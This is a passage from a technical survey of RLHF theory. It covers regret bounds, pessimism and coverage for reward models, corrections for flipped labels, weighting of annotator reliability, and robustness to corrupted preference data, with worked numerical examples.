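Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0, and the comparison policy mostly gives the good one. If VPO happens not to try the good response early on, its estimate of how the two poor responses compare with the good one stays uncertain. VPO therefore keeps trying the poor responses, but it compares them with each other, which doesn't reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least half a unit per episode for about e^(r_max/λ)/2 episodes, where r_max is the largest reward it allows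 for and λ is the KL weight. With r_max = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is about 11,000 episodes.

Li and Yan also find a problem with the obvious repair, which is to compare each new response with one from the reference policy, much as the proof above did. If the reference policy nearly always gives a very poor response, both a good response and a slightly better one beat it almost every time, so the labels don't show which is better. With rewards of 0, 8 and 10, and a reference policy that gives each good response once in 10,000 times, the learner can remain short of the best policy for 10,000 episodes. This result is weaker than the one for VPO because it guarantees a loss of only 0.01 per episode, with probability at least 1/64.

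Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. As both policies improve, the comparisons stay close enough to be informative. With no KL penalty, the algorithm's regret grows as √K and only polynomially with the reward range. With a penalty, and under a condition on how far the reference policy departs from human preferences, regret grows as K^((λ+1)/(λ+2)), or K^(2/3) at λ = 1. The analysis covers a fixed list of A responses to a single prompt, and the bound contains a factor of A². A language model can produce far too many responses for the bound to be directly useful.

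### Logarithmic and bounded regret

Regret grows much more slowly when the target includes the KL penalty, as in the logarithmic bounds mentioned earlier. Consider two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, and let e be the learner's error in estimating the gap between their rewards. Without a penalty, the learner gives the response with the higher estimated reward. If that is the wrong one, it loses the true gap, which can be as large as e. With a penalty, its probabilities change gradually as the estimate changes, and its loss under the penalised target is at most e²/(8λ). For e = 0.1 and λ = 1, the maximum loss is 0.00125, compared with 0.1 without the penalty.

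The learner therefore has to add up squared widths in step 4, instead of the widths. In the example with ten features and 10,000 comparisons, the widths sum to 618 but their squares sum to only 75. In general, the squares sum to about d log K, which is why regret becomes logarithmic.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared error appears with any strongly convex penalty, not only KL. A strongly convex penalty curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. The model also allows cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, provided that the link function is known. The bound grows steeply with d, since it is the smaller of two expressions, one proportional to d⁴(log K)²/λ and the other to d²√K. With d = 10, λ = 1 and the remaining constants set to 1, the logarithmic expression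 becomes smaller only after about 2 billion episodes.

The √K lower bounds still hold for plain reward. A typical hard case has two responses whose rewards differ by 1/√K. With K = 10,000, the gap is 0.01 and the better response wins 50.25% of comparisons. On average it wins 25 more comparisons than half, but random variation is about 50, so the learner can't reliably tell which response is better. If the learner picks the worse one in a third of the episodes, it loses about 33 units of reward, and this loss grows as √K.

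The same problem is easy under the penalised target with λ = 1, because a learner can do well without finding the better response. A learner that ignores the labels and picks at random, as the reference policy does, loses at most 0.01²/8 per episode, or 0.125 over the 10,000 episodes. Even the best policy under this target gives the better response only 50.25% of the time. Measured by plain reward, that policy would lose about 50 units over the same episodes.

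Greedy sampling fits a reward model and uses the best penalised policy for it, with no bonus for uncertainty. Wu and colleagues' theorem for this method also assumes Bradley–Terry labels, rewards between 0 and 1, and a finite model class that contains R*. Each episode compares a response from the policy with one from the reference policy. Deliberate exploration is unnecessary because the penalty forces the policy to keep giving every response that the reference policy gives.

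Under the KL penalty, the regret bound for the optimistic algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* has a factor of 1/λ instead of the e^(1/λ) described earlier. At λ = 0.1, that factor is 10 instead of about 22,000. In simulations with six responses and λ = 1, where e^(1/λ) is only 2.7, Wu and colleagues found that greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism. Those simulations provide little evidence about weak penalties. According to Li and Yan, the best values of λ reported for InstructGPT were about 0.01 to 0.02, and e^(1/λ) is about 5 × 10²¹ even at λ = 0.02.

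*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses a different definition of regret. It considers only the response that the fitted reward model ranks first, and defines regret as the reward lost by giving that response instead of the truly best one. Under this definition, the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a constant however large K becomes, rather than growing logarithmically.

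Kang's proof assumes that, for every candidate reward function, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed margin. This excludes the hard case above, where the gap shrinks as K grows. Once the estimates are accurate to within the margin, the top response is correct and the regret is zero. The probability that they are still too inaccurate falls exponentially with the number of labels, so the expected losses add up to a finite total. The proof also assumes that the model class contains R* and is compact (roughly, that finitely many functions approximate it well), and that the learner finds the exact best fit.

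Kang defends the margin by arguing that people can't reliably distinguish small differences in reward. But a language model can usually word its best answer in several almost equally good ways, in which case no single response leads by a fixed amount. The constant may also be enormous. For pairwise labels and rewards between −1 and 1, it includes a factor of e^(8/λ), which is about 3,000 at λ = 1 and 5 × 10³⁴ at λ = 0.1.

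In Kang's simulation, the total regret levelled off after about 100 rounds, far sooner than one would expect from such constants. The simulation used six responses, and Kang searched for a problem with a clear margin and accepted the 47th candidate. The regret does not count the responses that the policy gave while collecting labels, so it suits a developer who will use the finished reward model to select answers, but not one who cares about what users see during training.

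### Learning from a fixed dataset

Developers often collect all their labels before training the policy. Optimism is then a poor strategy, because there will be no further comparisons to correct an overrated response. In an influential early analysis of this case, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) showed that, for linear rewards under Bradley–Terry, maximum likelihood estimates the reward well in directions that the data cover, but a policy trained on the estimate can still do badly. Their remedy was pessimism, which means judging each policy by its lowest value under any reward in the confidence set.

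Suppose response A has beaten the reference in 73% of 10,000 comparisons, so its estimated advantage is 1.0, give or take 0.05. Response B has won four of five, for an estimated advantage of 1.39, give or take 2.2. A greedy learner picks B because its estimate is higher. But a response that is no better than the reference wins at least four of five comparisons 19% of the time, so if the data contain 100 such responses, each compared five times, about 19 will look at least as good as B. The pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the two ranges, 0.95 and −0.8, and picks A.

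Let L(π) be the lowest value of policy π within the confidence set, and let π* be the best policy. The pessimistic policy π̂ maximises L, so V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*). The shortfall V* − V(π̂) is therefore at most V* − L(π*), which depends only on the uncertainty about π*. The data therefore need to cover the best policy, but not every policy the learner might consider. For a greedy learner, the same argument also requires the data to cover the policy it chooses.

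Theorists measure coverage by the largest ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its share of the data. A KL penalty limits this ratio, so it can partly replace pessimism. Wu and colleagues prove that if the data cover the reference policy, a greedy learner with a fixed dataset needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the best penalised policy. Without the penalty, lower bounds require about 1/ε² labels.

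The constants are again smaller for strong penalties. With a million candidate reward functions, data drawn from the reference policy, ε = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem of Wu and colleagues requires about 200,000 comparisons at λ = 1 and 130 trillion at λ = 0.1.

Computing a confidence set for a neural network is as hard here as it is online. Developers can instead train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several ways of combining the scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

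pessimistic reward = −λ log(average of e^(−r/λ)).

If half the models score a response 5 and half score it 0, the mean is 2.5 and the worst case is 0. The formula gives 0.69 at λ = 1 and 2.19 at λ = 10. A response that all the models score 2 would rank above this one at λ = 1 but below it at λ = 10. Such methods help only where the reward models disagree. Models trained on the same labels may all learn the same mistake, and then the formula subtracts nothing from the mean.

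### Small reward errors and large regret

Coverage also explains why a reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose that of 1,000 sampled responses, 999 deserve a score of 9.9 and get it, while one deserves 0 and gets 10. The average error is 10/1,000 = 0.01. A random pair of samples includes the overrated response about 0.2% of the time, so the error would barely lower measured ranking accuracy. But a policy that maximises the score always gives that response and loses 9.9 units.

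A policy's average error is at most the average error on the data multiplied by the coverage ratio. The overrated response makes up 1/1,000 of the data and all of the policy's output, so the ratio is 1,000 and the limit is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is the policy's actual error. Tests on the original data measure only the average error of 0.01, so finding the ratio requires other information.

A KL penalty can help, but the policy changes abruptly from safe to unsafe as the penalty's weight λ falls. If the reference policy gives the overrated response once in 1,000 times, the trained policy gives it 13% of the time at λ = 0.02 and 96% of the time at λ = 0.01. In online learning, annotators would soon see the response often and mark it down, but no one corrects it when the dataset is fixed.

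*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) analyses both pessimism and an alternative to it. If the learner knows that the average error is at most ε, the lowest possible value of a policy is its estimated value minus ε times its coverage ratio. In the example, the overrated response falls from 10 to 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0, while the common response falls only from 9.9 to 9.89, so the pessimistic learner correctly picks the common response. Its regret is at most 2ε times the coverage ratio of the best policy, or about 0.02 here.

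The drawback of pessimism is that it may rule out good options to guard against errors that would hardly affect the choice. For example, if every response is overrated by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise the worst-case regret instead of maximising the worst-case value. For each possible reward function, they compare the policy with the best policy for that function.

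Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and the total error across them may be as large as 2. Each strategy in the table assigns probabilities to the three responses.

| Strategy | Probabilities | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the top response | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximise worst-case value | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Minimise worst-case regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

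For the last strategy, regret is greatest when the true reward of one of the two leading responses is 2 higher than its score. If that is the top response, the best policy earns 5 and this strategy earns 4.25. If it is the second response, the best policy earns 4 and this strategy earns 3.25. The probabilities are set so that the regret is 0.75 in both cases. As the permitted error shrinks to zero, this strategy always gives the top response, and as the error grows, it approaches an even split among all responses. Wang and colleagues prove that when the reward model ranks the responses correctly but gets their scores wrong, minimising worst-case regret earns at least as much true reward as maximising worst-case value.

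For language models, they approximate this strategy by adding a bonus to the reward during training and allowing for more error as the policy moves away from its starting point. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on one reward model and judged it by a larger one. For each method, they recorded the largest improvement over the starting policy in the larger reward model's score. Their method reached 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms with no such protection. Penalising disagreement among several reward models gave 1.00, and maximising worst-case value gave 0.79.

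The ranking may depend on tuning. A simpler version of the regret method reached 1.17, less than either standard algorithm did. Wang and colleagues also used the second reward model to set the initial error allowance and tune other settings, so it did not provide a fully independent evaluation. No people rated the final responses. Even for the best method, the reward model used in training showed an improvement of 2.53 when the second model showed 1.43.

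The guarantee also requires the true reward to lie within the permitted error. A developer can estimate that error from more labels if the mistakes are random, but labels that share a bias will make the error look smaller than it is.

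## Random labelling errors and annotators of unequal reliability

The Bradley–Terry model allows annotators to pick the worse response sometimes, but assumes they rarely do so when the difference in reward is large. But an annotator who misreads the instructions or clicks the wrong button can reverse even an easy comparison. If these errors are random and there is one true reward R*, more labels can make up for them, provided the learner knows or can estimate how often they occur.

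### A known rate of flipped labels

Suppose that each label comes out reversed with probability ε, whatever the pair. If A would otherwise beat B with probability p, it wins in the recorded data with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If the true win rate is p = 0.80 and each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.2, the recorded win rate is 0.68. A reward model that ignores the flips fits a reward gap of ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75 instead of ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39. It still ranks the two responses correctly, because for any ε below 0.5 the recorded win rate is above one half exactly when the true one is.

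Large gaps shrink much more than small ones. At ε = 0.2:

| True gap | Win rate without flips | Recorded win rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 72.8% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 79.6% | 1.36 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 80.0% | 1.39 |

Even a response that should always win loses 20% of its recorded comparisons, so no fitted gap can exceed ln 4.

Given enough labels, random labelling errors don't change a policy that gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt. With a KL penalty, the policy also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. In the earlier example with λ = 1, the shrunken gap reduces A's share of the trained policy's responses from 80% to 68%. Lowering λ to 0.54 would restore the 80%, but it would not correct the rest of the reward model. For example, a true gap of 5 would still have the effect of a gap of 2.5.

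When outcomes vary by chance, the shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two policies. In the earlier example, Policy 1 always beat the reference by 2 units, while Policy 2 beat it by 10 half the time and trailed it by 1 the other half. If the learner fits a score to each outcome at ε = 0.2, Policy 1's lead shrinks to 0.99, while Policy 2's lead of 10 shrinks to 1.39 and its deficit of 1 shrinks to 0.57. Policy 2's mean lead is then 0.41, so it ranks second, although its true mean lead is more than twice Policy 1's.

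### Correcting the loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias by changing the loss. Let L be the usual loss for the label as recorded and L′ the loss for the same label reversed. They minimise

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on the original label. To see why, let L₁ be the loss on the label before any flip and L₂ the loss on the opposite label. With probability 1 − ε the label doesn't flip, and the formula gives [(1 − ε)L₁ − εL₂]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε it flips, and the formula gives [(1 − ε)L₂ − εL₁]/(1 − 2ε). In the average weighted by these probabilities, the L₂ terms cancel and the coefficient of L₁ is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

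At ε = 0.2, each recorded win for A counts as 4/3 of a win for A and −1/3 of a win for B. If A has won 68 of 100 comparisons, the corrected totals are 80 and 20, and the fitted gap returns to 1.39.

The correction can't restore the information that the flips destroyed. The flips reduce A's win rate from 30 percentage points above one half to 18, while the random variation in each label stays about the same. When a signal shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size, detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method needs this increase in labels on a fixed dataset whose responses cover every feature direction. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 2,500 at 49%.

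In online learning, a known flip rate ε changes the link function from the logistic σ(z) to ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z), which multiplies its slope by 1 − 2ε. The radius of the confidence set in the regret proof contains a factor of 1/(smallest slope), so by the same argument the regret bound still grows as √K but is 1/(1 − 2ε) times as large, or 5 times as large at ε = 0.4.

With few labels, the corrected loss can have no minimum. At ε = 0.2, nine wins in ten count as 11.7 wins and −1.7 defeats, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out by assuming a bound on the model's parameters.

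Many developers instead use label smoothing, which averages L and L′ with weights 1 − ε and ε. This keeps a model from becoming overconfident but shrinks the gaps further. In the example, the totals become 60.8 and 39.2, and the fitted gap falls from 0.75 to 0.44.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared these losses by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward and reversing 40% of the labels. They used DPO, a method from Rafailov and colleagues that needs no separate reward model. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached a mean reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 when trained on clean labels. Label smoothing gave 0.83, and the corrected loss gave 0.99. With a separate reward model, the correction raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94, recovering most but not all of the reward lost to the reversed labels.

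The developer has to supply ε, the rate at which labels are flipped. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.3, the correction turns a recorded win rate of 68% into 95%, and the fitted gap is 2.94 instead of 1.39. The developer can't detect the mistake from labels on this pair alone, because a gap of 0.75 with no flips also predicts 68%. Comparisons with an obvious answer can help the developer estimate ε. If annotators get 20% of those wrong, ε is about 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend tuning ε by cross-validation. However, if annotators mislabel confusing pairs more often than easy ones, no single ε is correct.

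### Weighting annotators by reliability

Annotators seldom all have the same error rate. Suppose that annotator k is right with probability qₖ, independently of the others, and that A and B are equally likely to be the better response. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds in A's favour by qₖ/(1 − qₖ), and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. After taking logarithms, the votes simply add up, each with weight

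ln(qₖ / (1 − qₖ)).

Three annotators who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time get weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the first picks A and the other two pick B, the odds are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4 to 1, in favour of A. A majority vote among the three is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the first annotator alone. An annotator who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 10% of the time gets −2.20, because reversing that person's answers makes them right 90% of the time.

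These weights are too large when annotators share mistakes, as AI judges often do.

A more common model in reward learning gives each annotator k a sharpness βₖ. The annotator then prefers A to B with probability σ(βₖ · g), where g is the reward gap. At a gap of 2, an annotator with sharpness 1 is right 88% of the time, and one with sharpness 0.5 is right 73% of the time. The log-odds of a right answer are βₖ times the size of the gap, so on any one pair the annotators' weights are proportional to their sharpness. Unlike an annotator with a fixed error rate, one with fairly low sharpness still becomes reliable when the gap is large enough.

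When these differences are known, the learner can also choose which annotator to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), the learner picks the annotator for each query so that its reward model converges quickly to the correct one. The most reliable annotator isn't always the best choice. A label provides βₖ²p(1 − p) of information about the size of the reward gap between two responses, where p is the probability that the annotator prefers A. At a gap of 5, this is 0.0066 for an annotator with β = 1, who almost always picks the better response, and 0.0134 for one with β = 0.3, who picks it 82% of the time. The learner would need about half as many labels from the second annotator to measure the gap equally well.

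Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues also consider cost in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2026). In their 2023 preprint of the same title, teachers differ in sharpness and price, and the learner weighs how much it would learn from an answer against what the answer costs. Freedman and colleagues call this problem a hidden utility bandit, include a procedure for estimating each teacher's sharpness, and apply the approach to a case study of vaccine testing.

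### Estimating reward and reliability together

Researchers can estimate reliability without an answer key from how often annotators agree. Let aₖ = 2qₖ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for a random one. If errors are independent, annotators j and k agree with probability (1 + aⱼaₖ)/2. In the example above, the first annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives a₁a₂ = 0.16, a₁a₃ = 0.16 and a₂a₃ = 0.04. Then a₁² = 0.16 × 0.16/0.04 = 0.64, so a₁ = 0.8 and q₁ = 0.9.

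This calculation requires all three annotators to label the same pairs. With a reward model, a learner can instead alternate between estimating the rewards using the current reliabilities and estimating each annotator's reliability from how well the rewards predict that person's labels. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole and Agarwal, 2026) derives such an algorithm for the sharpness model and reports that it withstands both random and adversarial workers.

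Reliability is harder to estimate when there are only two answers, as in most preference data. *REALM* (2026) fine-tunes language models on labels from several annotators and learns one reliability score for each. On four datasets with more than two options, it gave the reliable annotator a score between 0.81 and 0.99, when the true value was 0.9. On PIQA, a two-option dataset, it gave the reliable annotator only 0.28. With two options, random answers are correct half the time, so they are harder to distinguish from careful ones. The method still ranked the annotators correctly by reliability in every test.

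*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) estimates reward and expert reliability while training a simulated robot. Its method, TriTrust-PBRL, uses the sharpness model but allows each expert's coefficient, βₖ, to be negative. Training tends to raise the coefficient if the expert's labels agree with the current reward model, and to move it towards zero if the labels are unrelated to the reward. Labels that consistently contradict the reward push the coefficient below zero, which in effect reverses that expert's labels. The experts don't need to label the same pairs, because all their labels train one shared reward network.

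On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time when one of its four simulated experts had reversed preferences. PEBBLE, which weights all labels equally, had a success rate near zero, and RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. When that expert answered at random instead, every method learned the task and the differences were smaller.

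A reversed expert can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, a group of two reliable experts, two random experts and one reversed expert led to a final reward of 533. Replacing the reversed expert with a third random one reduced the reward to 263. The advantage appeared in three of four such tests and disappeared by 3,000 labels. With only five runs per setting, the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

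Hosseini and colleagues also tested a version that gives each expert a fixed probability of answering correctly instead of a sharpness. On the same walking task, this version learned more slowly and levelled off at a reward of about 850, compared with 950 for the full method. But these tests favour the full method, because all the experts were simulated using the sharpness model it is built on.

### What the labels cannot determine

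Comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the reward. Estimating the annotators' reliabilities as well leaves the reward's scale and sign ambiguous, because the label probabilities depend only on the products βₖ · g, where βₖ is annotator k's reliability and g is the difference in reward between the two options.

First, reversing the sign of the reward and of every βₖ changes none of the products. The agreement calculation had the same ambiguity, since a₁² = 0.64 also allows a₁ = −0.8. The three annotators would then be right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, with exactly the same agreement rates. This ambiguity is serious because a policy that maximises the reversed reward selects the worst behaviour.

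The usual remedy is to assume that reliable annotators outnumber those with reversed preferences. Hosseini and colleagues build this assumption into training by starting with every reward at zero and every coefficient at the same positive value. The first update then weights all experts equally, so the larger group determines its direction. In all 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one reversed expert, the learned reward had the correct sign. Starting from large random rewards instead gave the correct sign in only 36% of runs. With ten experts, the equal start gave the correct sign about 99% of the time whenever reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones.

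Relying on a majority works in these tests because the reliable and reversed experts have coefficients β of equal magnitude. When the gap g between two responses is small, annotator k picks the better one with probability of about 1/2 + βₖg/4, so the direction of the first update depends on the sign of the sum of the coefficients. If three annotators have β = 0.2 and one has β = −1, the sum is −0.4, and training would start in the wrong direction even though three of the four annotators are reliable. A few comparisons with known answers, or one annotator whom the developer trusts, would be enough to determine the correct sign without a majority.

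The second ambiguity concerns scale. Doubling every reward and halving every βₖ also fits the data equally well. Hosseini and colleagues remove this ambiguity by convention, setting the largest coefficient to 1 in absolute value. The choice matters if training includes a KL penalty, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving λ. To find the real scale, a developer needs a pair whose reward gap is known. If the gap is 1 and an annotator picks the better response 73% of the time, that annotator's sharpness is 1.

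The learned rewards for different parts of the data can also end up on different scales. Suppose one annotator labels only tax answers and another only poems. The learner could double all reward gaps between poems and halve the second annotator's sharpness without changing any prediction. Hosseini and colleagues prove that only a single common scale and sign remain undetermined if two conditions hold. A chain of comparisons must link all trajectories, and a chain of shared pairs with unequal rewards must link all annotators with nonzero coefficients. Their robot experiments don't meet the second condition, since each expert labelled a separate set of pairs. The shared reward network connects the experts' data in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

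### Datasets with a corrupted fraction

Errors may also be deliberate, or too irregular for any rate to describe. In the harshest model, an attacker inspects the dataset and changes whichever labels they like, up to a fraction f of the total. If A has won 80% of its recorded comparisons with B and the attacker could have changed 10% of them, the original win rate may have been anything from 70% to 90%. The reward gap could then be between 0.85 and 2.20, and more data of the same kind won't narrow this range. The attacker can do even more damage by concentrating on a few pairs. If one pair accounts for 5% of the data, an attacker who can change 10% of all labels can reverse every label for that pair.

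*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) uses trimmed maximum likelihood. The algorithm fits a reward model, sets aside the fraction f of labels that are least probable under the model, refits on the rest, and repeats. It then trains a policy with a method that also tolerates corrupted data. When the dataset is large, the guaranteed bound on loss depends on f and on what the data cover. The table leaves out all other factors.

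| What the data cover | Growth of the guaranteed loss | f = 1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | f · e^√(ln(1/f)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| The directions that the best policy uses, with a further limit on its average features | √f | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| The directions that the best policy uses | f^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

If the corrupted fraction stays the same, these limits don't shrink as the dataset grows. A developer who trains a policy once and then uses it for K episodes may lose that amount in each, so the guarantee allows regret to grow in proportion to K. The factors missing from the table can also make the bounds uninformative. The √f bound, for example, contains a factor of d^(3/2), about 32 for ten features. At f = 1%, multiplying this by √f gives about 3.2 even for a single-step task, as much as the largest reward the theorem's assumptions allow. The algorithm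 also needs a value for f, which a developer would usually have to guess.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every label but limit the influence of suspicious ones. In ordinary training, a label's influence on the reward model is proportional to 1 − σ(g), where g is the current reward gap in favour of the recorded winner. This factor is 0.007 for a label that agrees with a gap of 5 and 0.993 for one that contradicts it, so mistakes on easy pairs have the most influence. Bukharin and colleagues add a separate correction to the gap for each label and penalise nonzero corrections. This caps each label's influence at a level the developer chooses.

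The cap also affects valid labels. If A wins 80 of 100 comparisons with no corruption, a cap of 0.5 halves the maximum pull of B's 20 wins, and the fitted gap rises from 1.39 to 1.95. The method treats some of the ordinary variation in annotators' choices as error.

For a finite list of prompts and responses, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the reward is at most a constant times

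(4s + C₀N) / n,

where s is the number of corrupted labels, N the number of prompt–response combinations, n the number of labels, and C₀ another constant. If s stays at 100 while n grows, the error disappears. If 1% of labels are always corrupt, the term 4s/n remains at 0.04 however large the dataset becomes. The bound on the reward error itself then grows as the square root of the corrupted fraction.

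This theorem doesn't show that the correction terms help, because its choice of penalty weight makes every correction zero. The weight is 1/n in a loss that averages over n labels, which is equivalent to a cap of 1. A label's pull is always below 1, so the method reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood. The evidence that a lower cap helps comes from experiments. Bukharin and colleagues report that their method beat standard training on three simulated robots under several kinds of error. They also report that it beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarisation with Llama 2 7B, as judged by Claude 3.

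*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) sets a stricter standard. A flipped label's influence must fall to zero as the model's probability that the recorded loser is the better response approaches one. The paper proves that Dr. DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, doesn't meet this standard. Trimming removes the influence of such labels entirely. But a model may also give a correctly recorded label a probability near zero because most annotators disagree with the person who gave it.

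### When a minority is consistent

Mandal and colleagues count human subjectivity as a source of noise, and Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias among the causes of incorrect labels. Methods built on these definitions reduce or remove the influence of annotators who have a different goal.

Suppose that 84% of annotators favour A, 16% favour B, and each annotator chooses their favoured answer 90% of the time. With equal weights, A wins 77% of comparisons and the fitted reward gap is 1.22. A model that learns a reliability for each annotator can fit the labels better by giving the minority negative reliabilities. The gap then rises to ln 9, or 2.20, which is what the majority's labels alone would give. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and λ = 1, the trained policy gives A 90% of the time instead of 77%. If reliabilities could not be negative, the policy would be the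 same, but the model would ignore the minority's labels rather than reverse them.

In simulations by Hosseini and colleagues with three reliable experts and one reversed expert, the average coefficients were about 0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the reversed one. The paper calls the reversed expert adversarial, but someone who sincerely wanted the opposite outcome would give the same labels. With one reliable expert and three reversed ones, training produced the wrong sign in all 200 runs and reversed the labels of the only expert who followed R*. The coefficients therefore measure agreement with the dominant group, which is the same as accuracy only if that group is right.

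A minority of annotators usually disagrees with the majority on only some questions. Suppose the minority shares the majority's view on 80% of pairs and takes the opposite view on the other 20%, which concern whether a model should refuse a request. A minority annotator who is 90% consistent then gives the majority's answer 74% of the time overall. The log-odds formula gives this person a weight of 1.05, compared with 2.20 for someone in the majority. Their votes therefore count for less than half as much, both on refusals and on the pairs where the two groups agree.

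A careless annotator who shares the majority's goal and is right 74% of the time would get the same weight as the dissenter, 1.05. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that a single coefficient can't represent reliability that varies with context, and leave this to future work. Asking both annotators the same questions twice would tell the two apart, since the careless one would repeat an answer about 62% of the time and the dissenter 82%.

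## Several sources that deviate from one objective by a bounded total

Correcting for flipped labels and weighting reliable annotators both require a model of how people make errors. Shi and colleagues avoid this requirement in a March 2026 preprint on multi-source preferences, which contains proofs but no experiments. They keep the ideal judge, whose preferences follow R*, and let each source deviate from it in any way, as long as the deviations add up to no more than a fixed total. The learner learns faster from several sources than from one when this total is small, but no number of sources can make up for a large total.

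### The imperfection budget

In every episode, M sources compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Let pₖ* be the ideal judge's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory in episode k, and let pₖ(m) be the same probability for source m. The imperfection budget, ω, limits the total gap for each source:

sum over k = 1, …, K of |pₖ(m) − pₖ*| ≤ ω.

With K = 10,000 and ω = 10, a source could be off by 0.5 in 20 episodes or by 0.001 in all 10,000.

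The budget measures differences in probability, so it counts every lasting difference, even for a source with exactly the right goal, but not the chance variation in a single label. At a reward gap of 2, a source with sharpness 0.5 prefers the better option 73% of the time, compared with 88% for an ideal judge with sharpness 1, so each such comparison uses 0.15 of the budget. Accidentally flipping 20% of labels turns an 80% preference into a 68% one, which uses 0.12.

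Regret here is the shortfall in win rate against the reference policy, so each episode adds at most 1. Ignoring logarithms and the number of features, Shi and colleagues bound the regret by √(K/M) + ω for a learner that already knows how its actions change the situation. They also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm's regret is at least a constant times the larger of these two terms.

### What no learner can avoid

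The term √(K/M) comes from randomness in the labels. Suppose all M sources are perfect and there are d possible actions. The ideal judge prefers one action to the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ, and each of the others with probability 1/2. The learner gets M labels per episode, so it has MK labels to divide among the d actions. Detecting an advantage of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² labels per action. If Δ is about √(d/(MK)), the learner has slightly too few labels to identify the better action, so it loses Δ in a large share of the episodes. The total loss is then about ΔK, or √(dK/M).

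More exactly, averaged over which action is the good one, the learner chooses it with probability at most 1/d + Δ√(2MK/d). The expected regret is therefore at least

ΔK · (1 − 1/d − Δ√(2MK/d)).

With d = 10, K = 10,000 and M = 5, the square root is 100, and the expression reaches its maximum of about 20 at Δ = 0.0045. With a single source, the maximum would be 45, or √5 times as large.

The term ω comes from sources whose answers don't reveal which action is better. Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with the same two actions. In the first, the ideal judge prefers action 1 to the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ and action 2 to the reference with probability 1/2. In the second, these probabilities are swapped. In both, every source answers by flipping a fair coin.

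The labels carry no information, however many sources there are, so the learner can't tell which world it is in. Averaged over the two worlds, it picks the wrong action half the time and loses ΔK/2. A source deviates by Δ only when the learner picks the better action, so its total deviation is at most ΔK. Setting Δ = ω/K keeps every source within its budget, and the learner loses at least ω/2 in at least one of the worlds. (Shi and colleagues cap Δ at 1/4, which matters only for very large budgets.) With ω = 100 and K = 10,000, the hidden advantage is 0.01 and the loss is at least 50.

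### Where extra sources stop helping

The two terms of the bound are equal when ω = √(K/M). With 10,000 episodes and five sources, that is near ω = 45, or an average deviation of 0.0045 per comparison. The table shows how the bound changes with the number of sources, ignoring constants.

| Sources | ω at which the terms are equal | Average deviation at that point | Bound if ω = 10 | Bound if ω = 500 |
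|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0100 | 110 | 600 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.0045 | 55 | 545 |
| 20 | 22 | 0.0022 | 32 | 522 |

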